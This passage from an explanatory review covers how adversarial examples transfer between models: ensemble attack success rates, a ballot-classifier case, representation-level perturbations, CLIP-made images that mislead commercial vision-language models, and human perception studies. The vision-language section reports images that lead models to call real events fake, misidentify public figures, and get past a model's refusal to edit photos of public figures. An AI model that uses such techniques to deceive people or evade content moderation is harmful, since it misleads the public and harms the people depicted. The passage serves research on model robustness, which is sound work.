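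Averages over sources can hide how vulnerable a target is. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if at least one of many perturbed versions fooled the target. They left out every source that shared the target's design or had seen all of its manipulated training images. With two attacks and the remaining 30 or 40 sources per target, each image had 60 or 80 versions. On average, at least one version fooled the target for 64.48% of the images. An attacker with one try wouldn't know which version to use, but one who could test several might come much closer to this rate than to 7% or 20%.

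### A case of almost no transfer

Transfer can also fail almost completely even when other attacks easily fool the target. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that classify bubbles on scanned ballots as blank or filled. The greyscale images have only 2,000 values each. For the transfer attacks, they trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and used it to make the adversarial examples.

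One target was CaiT, a vision transformer with about 57 million parameters. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the transferred examples left its accuracy at 100%. Four other transfer attacks, with other limits on the perturbation, also had no effect, and a sixth lowered accuracy only to 94.6%. But three attacks that queried CaiT directly cut its accuracy to about 50% at the same L-infinity budget. Adversarial examples therefore existed within that budget, but the attacker did not find them by using the substitute.

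A failed transfer attack from one source model is weak evidence that the target model is safe. Acharya and colleagues also report that models highly robust to attacks designed only for them still misclassified adversarial examples made on other models.

### Perturbing inputs and perturbing representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed that transfer depends on where the attacker adds the perturbation. The attacks described so far change the input, which every model receives in the same form. An attacker with full access to a model could instead change its internal representation, the list of activations at some layer. Two models can represent the same image differently, so a change that works on one model's activations may not work on another's.

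Their proof uses two networks. The first computes a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and a score $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second transforms the representation by an invertible matrix, $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and adjusts its weights to compensate, $\tilde w = Q^\top w$. The two transformations cancel, so both networks give every input the same score, and an input perturbation harms both equally.

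Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the representation changes the first score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For a two-number representation with $w = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 0)$, the first score changes by 0.5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta = (0, 0.5)$, so the second score doesn't change.

If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the share of the harm that carries over is the cosine of a random angle. Its average size is about

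$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

which is 3.5% when $H = 512$. Half the time, the change even moves the second score in the opposite direction. The chance that more than 20% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

The first half of this argument is true by construction, since two networks with identical answers must share all their adversarial examples. Real networks differ in their answers, and the proof doesn't show how similar two networks must be for input perturbations to transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

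They also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting parameters. They searched for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Perturbations of the images worked about as well on the other networks as on the source network, or slightly less well. Perturbations of a hidden layer worked on the source network but seldom on the others, except at the first layer, where some partly transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. The L-infinity limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0, which would be enormous for images with values between 0 and 1, so this experiment is weak evidence about small perturbations.

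Similarly, attacks on language models' safeguards often work on other models when they are written as text, but attacks that perturb internal representations mostly fail to transfer unless the models' representations are closely aligned.

### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. If its developer doesn't disclose the network that processes the picture, an attacker has to rely on transfer. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial images using public CLIP models, which represent a picture and a matching caption by similar lists of numbers. They used PGD and other long-established techniques to get a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

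In one test, they perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the words "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they perturbed photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. The perturbation limit was 8/255 in both tests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The second test excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people.

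| Model | Called the event fake | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | | |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The last column would also include people a model could not name from the clean photograph, so it may overstate the attack's effect. Such failures are less likely to explain the targeted rates. In 2016, targeted examples made on one ImageNet network almost never transferred, even with much larger perturbations. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but targeted transfer is clearly no longer rare.

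In the test with public figures, Zhang and colleagues found that targeted attacks almost never succeeded on any model with a budget of 4/255, and succeeded much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. A budget of 4/255 was enough for an easier task. They perturbed a picture of an Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of candy, and most of the six models they queried then recommended a cheaper Samsung watch instead.

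The attacks also affected content moderation. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to place any of ten public figures in a new scene, but accepted 86% of the same requests when the photographs were perturbed so that it no longer recognized the people.

Even at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, these perturbations tended to leave faint patterns that an attentive person could notice in a high-resolution picture. Three of the models described a clean picture of a woman and its perturbed copy as two different people. When asked which picture had been manipulated, they picked the right one from its visible noise but still did not connect it with the original.

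The attack failed most often on pictures with prominent text. Perturbing only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article fooled none of the models, while perturbing the whole screenshot sometimes worked. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255, and even then the models often mentioned the name printed on the box. Long answers could also reveal the attack, as when Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes for its "Air Jordan styling". Zhang and colleagues chose the clean and target pictures by hand, so their rates don't apply to randomly chosen pictures. But an attacker could test several versions in private and use only one that works.

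They think that the perturbations transfer because they encode concepts rather than quirks of one model's decision boundary. When they optimized random pixels to match the text "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible, along with fragments of the words. This fits the argument about aligned representations. A perturbation that moves a picture towards a concept in CLIP's representation should mislead another model to the extent that its representation resembles CLIP's. But outsiders cannot inspect the representations of closed models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so this explanation remains untested for those models.

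### People who see a picture briefly

If adversarial examples transfer between very different networks, they might also affect human vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made targeted examples on ten ImageNet networks at once, with a blurring layer in front of each to imitate the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 grey levels, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks not used to make the examples.

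Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures were clean, some had a perturbation towards the other class, and some had the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation had the same pixel changes, but they no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

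People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on either of the others. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect for an experiment that is apparently the same one, since the design and numbers of participants match. The error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one, a moderate effect of 0.66 standard deviations.

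The perturbation could cause part of that increase by hiding important parts of the animal or vegetable. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, participants still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

Another condition makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole effect. Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed by 40 grey levels towards one of the two answers. If the perturbation had only degraded the picture, people would have chosen each answer equally often. They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). The bias was statistically significant when people answered quickly, but not when they answered slowly.

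Researchers disagreed about how far people and machines agree on adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people could often predict the label a machine would give an adversarial image, even for some images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it fell nearly to chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of these images were not slightly altered photographs, so neither study shows whether small perturbations affect people.

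### People who take their time

Veerabadran and colleagues used small perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, and gave participants no time limit. They showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. This comparison allowed them to detect a weak influence from the perturbations that the obvious content of the photograph would otherwise hide.

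They ran three main versions of the experiment, each with nearly 400 people:

- One copy had a perturbation towards the photograph's own class and the other a perturbation away from it. People preferred the first copy, by 3 to 5 percentage points more than chance.
- One copy had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The bias towards the first was 5 to 7 points.
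- The two copies had perturbations towards two different wrong classes, and the question alternated between those classes. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The last version is the most convincing, because if people had simply picked the more distorted copy, their choice would not have depended on the question. The bias grew with the perturbation budget, but it was present even at two grey levels. At that budget, people chose the networks' favoured copy 52% of the time, an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations. A network not used to make the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

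These experiments measured a slight preference between two pictures, not whether people misidentified them. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors even with perturbations as large as 16 grey levels. Adversarial perturbations therefore carry some information that people also respond to, but at these sizes they almost never change what people think they see.

The type of network used to make the perturbations also affected people's choices. When they chose between a perturbation from a convolutional network and one from a network with self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers, they picked the self-attention one as more like the target class about 61% of the time. The self-attention network relied more on shape, and its perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive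 to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, whether or not the network is built like the visual cortex.
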